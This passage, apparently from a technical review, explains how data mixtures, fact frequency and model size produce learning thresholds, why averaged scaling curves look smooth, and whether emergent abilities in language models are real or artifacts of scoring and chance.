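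Strict marking does not explain the jump, since it also appeared in validation loss. Gu and colleagues found the same effect in a task that a general method can solve. They mixed web text with exercises in finding the slope of the line through two points, such as (1, 2) and (3, 8), where the answer is 3. Models learned the task only above a certain mixing ratio. This suggests that skills, like facts, can have thresholds, though the evidence is from one narrow exercise.

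Some results are less clear-cut. Accuracy climbed gradually in the 70-million-parameter models. The runs with the two largest models, at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, used only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, so they provide little evidence of how models of that size behave after a normal amount of training.

### Why web text can crowd out a whole source

Lack of capacity does not by itself explain the failure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies alone and found that a well-trained model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 410-million-parameter model can hold about 820 million bits. Each of their biographies contains about 47 bits of detail, so a million of them would take up less than 6% of that capacity.

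The biographies would fit, but the model could also use that space to get better at predicting web text. Gu and colleagues compare this to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that will fit in a bag. If the items are small, the best approach is to pack them starting with those that have the highest value per unit of space. In a language model, an item's value is how much it lowers the average loss.

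This comparison leads to the threshold formula in four steps:

1. Let M be the model's capacity in bits. If the model uses all of it for web text, its loss on that text is C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. This has the same form as the term for model size in a scaling law.
2. One extra bit of capacity lowers this loss by αA/M^(α+1), which is the slope of the curve. The benefit shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If web text makes up a share 1 − r of the mixture, the benefit to the overall loss is (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1).
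3. Take a fact that needs H bits of storage and appears f times per training token. Until the model has stored it, each appearance adds H bits to the loss. Storing the fact therefore lowers the average loss by f × H, or by f for each bit of capacity used.
4. The fact is worth storing if f is greater than (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1). When r is small, the threshold frequency, f_thres, is therefore proportional to M^−(α+1).

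H cancels out in the third step. A longer fact takes more space but reduces the loss proportionally more, so how often it appears matters, rather than its length.

The formula explains why the biographies behaved as a group. Every person appeared equally often, so storing any one biography was as useful per bit as storing any other. Below the threshold, web text was a better use of the model's capacity than any biography. A small increase in the biographies' share of the mixture could cross that threshold and make all of them better uses of that capacity at once.

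The argument assumes that training finds the best possible allocation of capacity. Real training only approximates this, and it takes time. Training time mattered when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk data in a ratio of one to seven. When each useful fact appeared 100 times during training, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. The factor fell to 3 with 300 appearances and to 1.3 with 1,000.

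Longer training helped much more there than in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. One likely reason is that junk contains little worth storing, so the model eventually uses that capacity for useful facts. Good web text always contains more to learn, so it keeps taking up capacity.

### How rare can a fact be?

With α = 0.283, the threshold frequency is proportional to M^−1.283, so a model with ten times the capacity can learn facts that are 10^1.283, or about 19, times rarer. Gu and colleagues measured the threshold in models of different sizes and found an exponent of 1.152, which gives a factor of about 14. Setting α to 0.3478, the model-size exponent in Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimated scaling law, would give about 22. The exact factor is uncertain, but all three estimates are above ten, so the threshold frequency falls faster than capacity grows.

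Gu and colleagues looked for the same relationship in existing language models. They used PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and estimated how often each subject appears in training text from its Wikipedia page views. Within families of open models, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects. The popularity required fell nearly linearly with model size on logarithmic axes, as the formula predicts. This supports the formula, but page views only approximate frequency in a corpus, and the comparison varied model size rather than the data mixture, so it doesn't show that a change in data would cause a jump in these models.

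Total scores on factual questions rise smoothly with model size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that each tenfold increase in size improved the quality of factual recall by roughly the same amount. Size accounted for about 79% of the variation between models. Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse, possibly because of differences in training or data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fitted the same kind of relationship to 93 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and used it to estimate the sizes of proprietary models.

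These smooth totals are consistent with thresholds for single facts, because facts differ enormously in frequency and models of different sizes learn different ones. But even a single fact may not have a sharp threshold in practice. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how accurately a language model could reproduce the bibliographic details of academic papers. The model began to shift from inventing details to recalling them for papers with about 90 citations, and its recall became nearly perfect only at about 1,248. If citations are roughly proportional to how often a paper's details appear in training text, the transition covered a 14-fold range of frequencies.

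### What happens when the corpus grows?

The formula predicts that adding only web text to a corpus can prevent a model from learning facts it would otherwise have learned. Suppose a specialist collection of 30 billion tokens makes up 1% of a 3-trillion-token corpus. If the developer expands the corpus tenfold without adding to the collection, the collection's share falls to 0.1%. Each fact in it appears as many times as before, but its frequency in the corpus is ten times lower. If that frequency was only just above the threshold before the expansion, a new model of the same size would not learn the fact.

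A larger model can make up for this because its threshold is lower. The table shows how the margin (a fact's frequency divided by the threshold frequency) changes in three cases, assuming the specialist collection does not grow and is a small part of the corpus.

| Change | Frequency of the fact | Margin if α = 0.283 | Margin with the measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus grows tenfold, model stays the same | One-tenth | One-tenth | One-tenth |
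| Model grows tenfold, corpus stays the same | Unchanged | 19 times as large | 14 times as large |
| Both grow tenfold | One-tenth | 1.9 times as large | 1.4 times as large |

When model and corpus grow in proportion, the fact's frequency falls as 1/M and the threshold falls as 1/M^(α+1), so the margin grows only as M^α. A tenfold increase in both would push a fact over the threshold only if its frequency was already more than about half the threshold, or about 70% of it with the measured exponent. If the corpus grew more than 19-fold while the model grew tenfold, the margin would shrink.

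Ordinary growth is therefore a fairly weak way to cross a threshold from below, and deliberately changing the mixture is a much stronger one. If a developer uses synthetic data to make a rare source ten times larger, and the new text restates the same facts, those facts become almost ten times as frequent in one step. New text about other facts would raise the source's share of the mixture without making the original facts more frequent.

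Developers can also protect a small source by repeating it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies sources that cannot easily grow, such as text in less common languages, mixed with plentiful general text. The developer has to repeat the small source enough to influence the model, but not so much that the model memorises the text. If a source already gets four passes, keeping its share constant in a corpus four times larger would take 16 passes, well past the point where repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. Rewording the source for each pass should reduce the problem for facts, because the model would see the same fact in different words.

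The relevant measure of model size appears to be the total number of parameters. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token and so needs less compute than an ordinary model of the same total size. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Mixture-of-experts models also followed the general trend in *Predictable Confabulations* when compared by total parameters. A developer could therefore lower the threshold considerably by adding experts, with a much smaller increase in training compute.

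### Learning more from the same share

Gu and colleagues used their theory to design two ways to help a model learn from a source that makes up too little of the mixture. Both make each fact appear more often without increasing the source's share, and both improved learning on the invented biographies and on real ones from Wikipedia.

One method is to discard some of the biographies. If the rest still make up 20% of training, each remaining person appears more often. The formula gives a rough estimate of how many people to keep. With three-eighths of them, a 20% share makes each remaining biography as worthwhile to store as it was at a 40% share with everyone included. If the 410-million-parameter model then recalled 80% of the remaining biographies, it would know about 30% of the original collection, whereas it learned almost nothing when it trained on the full collection.

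The other method is to add compact versions of the same facts. If a biography takes 100 tokens and a bare list of its details takes 25, each fact can appear four times as often in the same number of tokens.

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) provides independent support for discarding data. Its method uses the training loss to choose which facts to keep, in order to reduce the number of facts and even out their frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a 110-million-parameter model trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model about ten times larger trained on the full text. The comparison is impressive partly because the larger model gained so little from its size. The improvement is useful, but much smaller than the jump from near zero to 80% in the biography experiment.

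Even a label can have a large effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the junk data reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 2 instead of 20. The models learned from the training data alone that text with this token was worth storing. On the real web, a site's name at the top of each page could have the same effect.

Compact rephrasing could use up some of the capacity it is meant to save, because a model may store two versions of the same fact separately. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) presented facts about 15,000 invented people both as biographies and as questions with answers. The two formats competed for the model's limited capacity, and the less ambiguous one got more of it.

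A developer could remove most of the people from a collection of biographies, restate their details more compactly or label every page without changing a published table of the training mixture's sources and their shares. But any of these changes could determine whether a model learned the collection.

### Has anyone found the same effect elsewhere?

There seems to be no exact independent replication of the biography experiment. In the closest study, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), Chan, Huang and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. Each corpus had 1.1 billion tokens, mostly natural text. Sentences stating correct comparisons of this kind made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of it.

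Chan and colleagues tested which of three things best predicted the models' choices: how often a country's name had appeared in training, its position in the question, or its actual area. All the models began by favouring the country mentioned more often. Models trained with 0% or 0.01% comparison data then settled into choosing by position, and the true areas never influenced their answers. Models with 0.1% also went through the position stage, but the true areas began to influence their answers after about 2,500 training steps. Models with 1% skipped that stage and began using the areas within the first 1,000 steps.

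A tenfold change in the tiny share of comparisons in the corpus therefore decided whether the models learned the task in the training time available. It is less certain that competition for capacity was the cause. At 0.01%, the corpus had about 110,000 tokens of comparisons, which is probably around 6,000 sentences, while the 215 countries and territories in the study form some 23,000 pairs. Those models may have seen too few examples. Gu and colleagues could rule this out because their longer runs supplied more biographies at the same low share, but Chan and colleagues report no similar test. The shares were also ten times apart, so the experiment cannot show how sharp the threshold is. At 0.1%, the influence of the true areas rose steadily once it appeared.

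Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, an open model family trained on natural text without their added comparisons. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-parameter model began to after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. This agrees with the prediction that larger models can learn from sparser data. But nobody varied the data in these runs, so they show a threshold in model size and only suggest one in the data.

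### When facts are not equally common

The biographies may have produced such a sharp jump because they were so uniform. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the transition could be less visible when a mixture contains many varied sources, as real training mixtures do.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, work out what competition for capacity looks like under a more realistic assumption. In their theory, different kinds of text share basic skills, such as grammar, and each kind also has specialised skills of its own. Some of these are common and many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. The model learns each domain's skills from the most common downwards until it runs out of capacity. If the power laws are similar across domains, the number of skills it learns from domain i is roughly proportional to

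(c_i × h_i)^(1/(b+1))

where h_i is the domain's share of the mixture, c_i is the cost of leaving one of its skills unlearned, and b describes how quickly its skills become rarer.

Under this formula, the number of specialised skills learned from a small domain changes smoothly with the domain's share of the data. With b = 0.3, halving that share reduces the number by about 41%. In the biography experiment, a smaller cut took the model from learning most of the source to learning almost none of it.

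Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 kinds of text. The formula's predictions of loss were off by 2.1% on average for mixtures not used to fit it. The best earlier formula had an error of 2.2% but needed 595 fitted constants, compared with 51 for theirs. Adding a term for how much data the model had seen of each kind of text reduced the error to 1.5%.

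These predictions are of average loss over whole domains, so they could be accurate even if single skills appeared abruptly. In the theory, a model has either learned a skill or not. If a domain's share falls by half, the model doesn't learn the rarest skills it would otherwise have learned from that domain, but it still learns the common ones. A small increase in the domain's share can make a skill just below the cutoff learnable.

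## Why does varied natural data tend to make progress smooth?

Natural text draws on a huge number of skills and uses some thousands of times more often than others. A model learns the common skills early and the rare ones late, so its average performance improves smoothly even if it learns each one suddenly. This is the main argument against sudden jumps at frontier scale. It works well for averages, but it doesn't apply to single abilities, and it fails when many skills become learnable at the same time.

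### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that language models learn indivisible skills, which they call quanta. A skill can be anything from a single fact to a method for adding numbers. At any time the model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. A scaling law follows in four steps:

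1. Number the skills from most to least used. Suppose that skill k is needed in a share p_k = c/k^(α+1) of training examples, where α is a positive constant and c makes the shares add up to 1.
2. Suppose that each example depends on one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. After n skills, the average loss is a, plus (b − a) times the combined share of all the skills the model still lacks.
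3. That combined share is approximately c/(α × n^α). The excess loss, meaning the part that further learning could remove, is therefore proportional to n^−α.
4. Suppose that the model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill the model learns is the one for which D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

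The result is a smooth power law, like the data term in the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, even though each individual gain is a jump. A similar argument works for model size. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the excess loss is proportional to N^−α, where N is the model's total number of parameters. Xu and colleagues used the same idea to motivate their formula, in which model size and distinct data together limit how many skills a model can learn.

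### A worked example

Let α = 1, which makes c about 0.608, and suppose the model needs 608 examples of a skill to learn it. The model then learns skill k when the dataset reaches 1,000 × k² examples. Let the loss be 1 on examples whose skill the model lacks and 0 on the rest.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.058 |
| 1 million | 31 | 0.019 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.0060 |
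| 100 million | 316 | 0.0019 |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the average loss to about a third. When the model learns skill 100, at 10 million examples, the loss on that skill's examples drops from 1 to 0, but the average loss drops only from 0.0061 to 0.0060.

The model gains 69 skills between 1 million and 10 million examples. Many abilities can therefore cross their thresholds between one model and the next while overall progress looks regular.

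### Evidence for jumps beneath the smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to decide whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the total loss declined smoothly. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a simple two-layer network. They also note that if the components the network must learn are too similar in strength, their learning times are not spread out enough to produce a power law.

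The evidence from real text is more mixed. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved over several sizes. This could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or that learning is gradual. They say that their assumption that skills are indivisible is probably their riskiest.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from realistic training in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and tracked its loss on individual tokens in held-out text. Typically, the loss on a token stayed level, fell during a limited stretch of training, then levelled off. These drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Tokens from books,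 papers and general web text tended to come first, and code came last. The spread of learning times and one standard shape for the drop were enough to reproduce the rate at which the average loss fell. The same approach worked across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes.

One weakness is that Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to every token's noisy record, which favours finding a single main drop. A drop confined to one stretch of training can also still be gradual.

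Some breakthroughs don't show up even in the loss on single tokens. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They divided each change in loss according to the direction in which the model's weights were moving, and grouped tokens that improved at the same time along the same direction. One group revealed the skill of carrying a digit, with 97% of its tokens requiring a carry. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss gave at most 51%. About 36% of the groups from the new method had breakthroughs after the average loss had levelled off, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden breakthroughs for points of grammar. The method takes a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues used it only on small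 models.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging can smooth progress. They trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks with different frequencies. The fall in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in loss on the median task. They have not tested their theory on natural language.

### What if models learn skills one at a time?

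In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas under the quantization model it would take ten times as long. The network began to make rapid progress on the rare task only when it had finished learning the common one.

They attribute this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale their adjustments. At first, the common task produces the strongest signal and largely determines the adjustments. Once the network has learned that task, its signal fades, and rescaling amplifies the weak signal from the rare task.

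The Domino model is an extreme case of this, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes the same time. In the worked example, going from 10 skills to 100 would take ten times as much training. The excess loss would be proportional to D^−α, so the exponents for data and model size would be equal.

Real scaling laws fit the Domino model better than the quantization model. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data. Given that model-size exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, and the Domino model predicts 0.348. But when Liu and his co-authors repeated the 500-task experiment with well-performing optimiser settings, the results tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

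Both models produce smooth averages because skills are still learned at different times. They differ in how long a rare skill takes to learn. If the Domino model is closer to the truth, increasing the training data adds more new skills than their frequencies alone would suggest.

### When many skills are equally common

Smoothing depends on skills having different frequencies, but a block of synthetic data can introduce many skills with the same frequency. Suppose a developer in the worked example adds synthetic data covering 1,000 new, equally common skills, and this data makes up 10% of the dataset. Each new skill appears in one example in 10,000, so all of them reach 608 examples when the dataset reaches 6.08 million.

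| Training examples | Loss from original skills | Loss from new skills | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| 6 million | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 6.2 million | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 million | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 |

The step returns and is now visible in the average, where about 3% more data removes more than 90% of the loss. Changing the mixture can have the same effect without extra data. At 5 million examples, raising the block's share from 10% to 13% gives each new skill 650 examples instead of 500, so the model learns all 1,000. The biography experiment by Gu and colleagues had a similar jump, although they explain it by competition for capacity, not by a minimum number of examples.

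Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, tested the role of frequency directly by training models of different sizes on invented biographies. When some people appeared much more often than others, following a power law, loss also fell as a power law as the models got bigger. When everyone appeared equally often, loss stayed almost flat up to a critical model size, dropped sharply and then levelled off. With equal frequencies, loss also no longer followed a power law in the amount of data.

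However, a uniform block doesn't always produce a step. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a forerunner of the quantization model in which one example is enough to learn something, so chance determines when each skill first appears. With 1,000 equally common skills, a model would still lack about 37% of them after 1,000 examples, 14% after 2,000 and 5% after 3,000. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, likewise derives a smooth exponential curve from equal frequencies. Chance matters much less when a skill takes hundreds of examples, because a count of examples that averages 608 typically varies by only about 25, or 4%.

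Differences in difficulty can also spread out the step. If some skills in the block needed 200 examples and others 2,000, the model would learn them over a tenfold range of data. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on arithmetic problems of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned shorter problems before longer ones, and its average loss fell in a nearly straight line.

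The riskiest kind of block is therefore uniform in both frequency and difficulty. Synthetic data generated from a few templates could come close. Developers who randomise their prompts to avoid repetition, as the K2-Horizon team did, probably also produce a wider range of difficulty.

Choosing data to make training more efficient might also make a model learn different things closer together in time. Wang and colleagues estimated when a small model would learn each token, then gave more weight to documents with many tokens it was expected to learn soon. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster, which is a useful speedup but far from a jump.

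### When many skills depend on the same one

The quantization model also treats skills as independent, but they often build on each other. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, despite differences in their training data. They mostly learned combined tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, after the component tasks.

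If many skills depend on one that the model lacks, learning that one could make all of them possible. Minniti and colleagues built 32 tasks, each combining a part unique to that task with a part shared by several tasks. On one task, the network learned the unique part and then stalled halfway. It completed the task as soon as it learned the shared part.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a shared prerequisite for recalling facts. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies in which everyone appeared equally often. The model soon learned general patterns, such as which universities were common, but then stalled before learning anything about individual people. The length of the stall was almost proportional to the number of people. During the stall, the model was developing the attention patterns (which earlier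 words it draws on) that it needed to connect a name with stored details. When the researchers restarted training with finished attention patterns from an earlier run, the stall disappeared. Even after a normal stall, the model's knowledge grew gradually.

Varied data can shorten such delays. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others in the training data, the stall was shorter, probably because the model could develop the shared mechanism on the most common people. Kim and colleagues shortened delays by mixing task families, and also by adding an easier version of the same task. For a puzzle about choosing among four words, adding a two-word version cut the delay from more than 180,000 steps to 3,200.

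This gives a second reason for smooth progress: a varied corpus is likely to teach widely used prerequisites early. It also means that a small addition to a corpus could, by teaching a missing prerequisite, let a model learn a skill it had long failed to learn. But a frontier model probably has the most widely shared prerequisites already, so such a jump is more likely within a specialised field.

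### When a task needs many skills at once

A small improvement in a model's per-step accuracy can greatly increase its success rate on long tasks. If the model completes each step with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n.

| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
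| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

On the 50-step task, improving per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 8% to 61%. A score that gave credit for each correct step would rise more gradually, but the higher completion rate is a real gain for anyone who needs the whole task done.

This formula does not produce a sudden jump by itself. For long tasks, p^n is approximately e^(−n(1−p)), so going from 10% to 90% success requires the error rate per step to fall by a factor of about 22, however long the task is. If the error rate fell as slowly as the average loss in the first worked example, this drop would take about 480 times as much data. A longer task delays the rise in success but does not reduce the factor by which data must grow to complete it.

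Long tasks magnify jumps in the skills they use. Suppose each step of a 50-step task needs a skill drawn at random from the dataset with the synthetic block. As the dataset grows from 6 million to 6.2 million examples, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.3% to 69%. If the model lacks even one skill that the task always needs, it fails every time, however good it is at everything else.

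A model can make considerable progress before its performance improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on ten problems, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the loss of the best models changed little over a wide range of compute and then fell rapidly. Sharp drops also occurred when only the amount of data varied. Before the drop, the models already represented useful intermediate results, such as the carries in addition. Erasing the carries from trained models greatly increased their loss, so the models depended on them. Each model trained on only one kind of problem, so gains in other skills could not smooth out the drop.

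Success rates on real tasks may be higher than p^n, because a model that notices its mistakes can correct them. But checking its work is also a skill, and if a model learned it suddenly, its success rate could rise on many long tasks at once.

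## Have real language models shown sudden jumps?

As language models have grown, their scores on many tests have risen abruptly from the level of guessing. All-or-nothing scoring explains some of these jumps, but others still appear with finer measures. Chance also affects when a model gains an ability. Researchers have rarely shown that a change in data caused such a jump, and the clear cases all involve small models.

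### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, which they call emergent. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10^22 calculations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance, and its developers suspected that its design was unsuitable for the task. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the training compute.

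Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring could be part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, small models' loss fell while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Such an ability can develop gradually.

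### How scoring can hide progress

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer is ℓ, which falls smoothly as the model grows. The model then gives each correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets all k tokens right with probability e^(−kℓ).

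The table shows an invented example with five-token answers, in which the loss per token halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Average wrong tokens out of five | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
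| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, but the two smallest models look almost useless if only fully correct answers count. The smallest gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether sudden jumps depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump when answers had four or five digits, but progress was smooth when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on accuracy. The researchers also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

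GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. By the same formula, the loss on a whole answer would have fallen about elevenfold, from 2.5 to 0.22, while the model grew 13-fold. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, the part of the average text loss that depends on model size would fall only about 2.5-fold over the same range. The improvement in addition may therefore have been smooth, but it was unusually fast.

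Schaeffer and his co-authors assume that loss on the task falls smoothly, and they cite scaling laws in support. Scaling laws don't establish this, because they describe average loss, which can hide sudden changes in individual skills. Their arithmetic results are more direct evidence, but they had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and with so few points a sudden change between two sizes can look gradual.

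### Thresholds that remain under finer scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens from the same corpus of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

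On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues checked both exams with two continuous measures. The first, the probability the models gave to the correct option, also began to rise only once loss had fallen to about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

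The Brier score improved before the threshold, but not necessarily because the models got better at identifying the correct answers. With four options, a model that always puts 100% probability on a randomly chosen answer scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident. Before the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

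This is good evidence that some thresholds are not caused by how tasks are scored. But scores rose gradually after the threshold, so it marks the start of improvement rather than a sudden jump in ability. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this corpus, because losses on different corpora are not directly comparable.

### Practice with the test

A model may know an answer but be unable to give it in the required form. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's knowledge of facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences by step 70,000, at multiple-choice questions by step 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only by step 868,000. A researcher who used only one of these formats could easily conclude that the model had just learned the facts when it had just learned the format.

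Training data can directly teach a model the format of a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the common practice of using knowledge of popular tests when training a model. This differs from cheating by training on the test questions themselves. To compare models more fairly, the researchers gave every model the same task-relevant training before testing it.

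Most of the apparent jumps then disappeared, including some that the choice of score could not explain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy now began to rise at a much smaller scale. Newer models had seemed to use compute better than older ones, but this advantage also disappeared.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports a similar effect. Training on examples of a task let weaker models perform above chance. When the task was judging whether sentences are grammatical, training on the full set of examples raised even the weakest checkpoint in the study above chance.

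These results weaken the case for fixed thresholds in model size, but they show that a little relevant data can have a large effect. Much of that effect probably comes from the model making better use of knowledge it already has, since it can't learn 57 subjects from a modest number of practice questions. Even so, users gain an ability they could not easily get from the model before.

### The role of luck

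Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump is due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed the test and one that did well.

As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped when successful runs became the majority. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see that jump and miss the gradual rise.

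Suppose a developer trains five models in turn, with a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill. A model scores 80% on a test if it learns the skill and zero if it doesn't. If the developer repeated the series many times, the average scores would rise in a straight line, from 8% to 24%, 40%, 56% and 72%. In a single series, however, the developer has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, and a 41% chance of seeing a later model fail after an earlier one has succeeded.

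In this example, the jump is a real difference between two models, but it doesn't reveal a threshold. Training the last unsuccessful model again with a different seed might have produced the skill without any change in size or data.

All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the two groups in the addition experiment. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of each answer, a continuous measure, and still found two groups. Loss on exam questions also split into two groups in their experiment with a partly reset language model, when those questions made up 10% of the training data. The ordinary training loss of the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, so it did not show the split.

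The addition task also had a real minimum model size. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, when the transformers had three layers or two attention heads per layer (an attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on). But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the jump seen in single runs would overstate the size the skill requires.

### What changes inside a model

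Baherwani and colleagues looked for the internal cause of sudden gains in the Pythia models. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on four simple tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out from a sentence which of two people received something. On these tasks, as on the repetition task, the probability of the correct token rose sharply. This probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise.

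The rise coincided with changes in where some attention heads looked. To test whether these changes mattered, Baherwani and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the last checkpoint before a model gained the ability and the first checkpoint after.
2. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head in the later one.
3. They copied these patterns into the earlier checkpoint one head at a time, leaving its weights unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
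4. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effect and copied their patterns together.

This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the processing the task needed but was using information from the wrong tokens. The ability usually depended on several heads. On the repetition task, the model needed both one head to attend to the previous token and another to locate the token to copy.

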